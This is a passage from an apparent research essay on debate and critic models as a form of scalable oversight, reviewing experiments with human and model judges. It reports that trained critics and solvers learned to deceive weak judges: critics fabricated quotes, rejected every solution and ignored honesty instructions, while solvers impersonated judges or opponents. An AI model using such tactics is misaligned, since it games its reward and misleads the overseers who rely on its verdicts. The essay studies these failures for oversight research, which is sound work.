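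Adding an opponent cut the liar's success rate from about 63% to 30%. It also cut the honest adviser's from 84% to 70%, because the honest adviser now faced someone citing evidence for the other answer. This is roughly what one would expect if judges can't check sources but know something about the subject. These judges had lived through the pandemic and started with accuracy well above 50%, so a liar had to contend with what they already knew, whereas no judge has any such knowledge of patient 9.

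The judges' confidence did not predict the truth well. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debate, scoring 0.231, and considerably worse after consultancy, scoring 0.335.

The comparison between debate and consultancy is flawed because the debate judges were a selected group. The consultancies came first, and the researchers then invited back 51 of the 68 judges, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and perhaps better at weighing arguments. They don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19, since their accuracy before each session was only about two percentage points higher than in the consultancies. The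 rise from 63.2% to 70.1% compares the same people before and after a debate, so it doesn't depend on this selection.

The study also used language models as judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about as often as people. Its accuracy was 78.5% when the researchers gave it a human participant's background and beliefs and told the debaters about them. Tests on 184 climate claims used only language models. About four-fifths of those claims were true, so a judge that called every claim true would have been right about 80% of the time. In both subjects, the relevant facts may have been in the models' training data.

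In 67% of the debates, two models that rated the transcripts both found that the debaters relied on conflicting evidence. They rarely found appeals to emotion. Carro and colleagues' human judges also heard factual claims they could not check. They finished lower, at 57.6%, but on different questions. The debaters in both experiments were general-purpose models following instructions, and nobody had rewarded them for fooling a judge.

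### Judges who take the critic's word

Work published in 2026 goes further by testing critics as a source of training rewards and by training debaters to win. Almost all of it uses mathematics, programming or logic puzzles, where the researchers know the right answer and the judge can in principle work it out.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used untrained debaters on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a second copy of that model said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The score was macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones.

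The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. Two puzzle-solving pairs gained 14.0 and 15.7 points. A programming pair gained 14.0 points with one set of instructions to the judge and 7.3 with a simpler set. In these pairs the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The other two pairs showed no significant change. Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference to any pair, so the gains came from the critic's first statement.

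Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairs that gained from debate, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the problem to see whether the critic was right. In the other pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of checking it. For example, when the small model gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but 16% to 31% with one.

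Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. A dispute over a hidden fact separates the two conditions. Bob knows far more than the judge about patient 9, but even a diligent judge can't check what he says and has to treat it as testimony.

These critics rarely made things up. When they erred, they usually endorsed a wrong answer rather than inventing an objection. But they were free to agree with the proposer and were not rewarded for winning.

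### Selecting the most convincing arguments

The research group Arcadia Alignment ran the best-of-n experiment, which imitated training by keeping the arguments the judge rated highest. It covered 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and computer-checked mathematics. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost around $500. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated how likely each solution was to be correct.

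On the programming questions, solutions chosen for their appeal to the judge were more convincing but less accurate. When the judge also saw a critique, it accepted fewer solutions, and the ones it preferred were more often correct. Adding a reply to the critique improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on the computer-checked mathematics.

This method can only find tricks that the model already uses occasionally. If Claude never invents a fact in 50 critiques, selection can't reveal that inventing one would work, whereas training can gradually make a very rare behaviour common. The judge also had to give a one-word verdict without reasoning first, and the critics could not think privately. They often announced a flaw, realised it wasn't one, and moved on to another, which made the judge suspicious even when they eventually found a real mistake. A trained critic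 that could think privately would avoid showing the judge these false starts.

### What critics learn when winning is rewarded

Actual training produced much more deception. In the July 2026 run whose critics learned to call every solution wrong, the debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B and the main judge was Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer version of the game, the critic spoke twice. It learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then call it wrong in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge, which could classify the solutions almost perfectly at the start, also came to reject more correct ones, though more slowly.

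The solver's accuracy still rose. With the weak judge, it ended up between the accuracy from training without a critic and that from training on the correct answers, although this comparison rests on a single run. The researchers suggest penalising a critic when the solver can show that its objection is baseless. This could work in mathematics, where the solver can point to the line that answers the objection. But if Alice says that patient 9 recovered and Bob objects, she has nothing to point to that would show his objection is baseless.

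Google DeepMind's experiment, in which a critic limited the solver's ability to fool the judge, used stronger models and harder problems. In the full paper, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report that the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% when it trained against the judge alone, 74.7% with a critic, and 77.3% when it trained on the correct answers. The critic therefore recovered 45% of the gap between training against the judge alone and training on correct answers, or about two percentage points. More importantly, accuracy with the critic held up during further training instead of falling.

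Both sides learned to invent facts, among other tricks. Without a critic, the solver began to add remarks written as if by the judge or an opponent. In one wrong solution to a puzzle about a stack of letters, it wrote that Bob could not find any flaws, although there was no participant named Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such impersonations.

The critic's fabrications were clearest when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then "routinely fabricates direct quotes" from the solution, or falsely claims that the solver misread the problem. The judge had the solution and could have exposed a fake quotation by looking for the words in it, but the critic often persuaded it anyway. Because the judge could have checked these lies, they are a milder case than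 lies about facts it cannot see. The result also confirms that training can teach a model to invent evidence, which the story experiments could not show because their software marked every fake quotation.

When the solver could reply, training with the weakened judge produced solvers almost as accurate as those trained with the normal judge and no reply. The reply let the solver direct the judge back to the solver's own words, but the solver also learned to use capital letters and to accuse the critic of dishonesty.

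By the end of training, the critic behaved the same whether or not it was told to be honest. The standard instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions, while an alternative version asked for the strongest case against every solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

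Teaching a critic to persuade the judge of the truth was much harder. In a separate test, a critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when the researchers rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge changed its verdicts too rarely or too unpredictably for the critic to learn from them. So even in mathematics, where an honest critic can point to the error, being able to tell right solutions from wrong ones was not enough to convince the judge.

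In a blog post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. After training, they plan to keep only the solver's first answer. On this view, a dishonest critic does no harm as long as correct solutions still earn more reward than incorrect ones.

The experiment also had a rule for one kind of claim that the judge couldn't check. Nobody could use a search engine or a calculator, and the instructions warned the judge that the solver might cite theorems that do not exist. The judge had to reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it in full. This burden of proof does little harm to an honest solver in competition mathematics, because the problems can usually be solved without such results. Under the same rule, the judge would reject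 every claim about patient 9, including the true one.

In a last test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers and disguise them. At first it obeyed, but during training it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as a solver with normal instructions. They think this was the easier way to win, since a correct solution is more likely to survive criticism and convince the judge. With patient 9, the judge can't assess the answer, so the truth convinces it no more often than a well-told lie, and the same training would give the solver no reason to stop lying.
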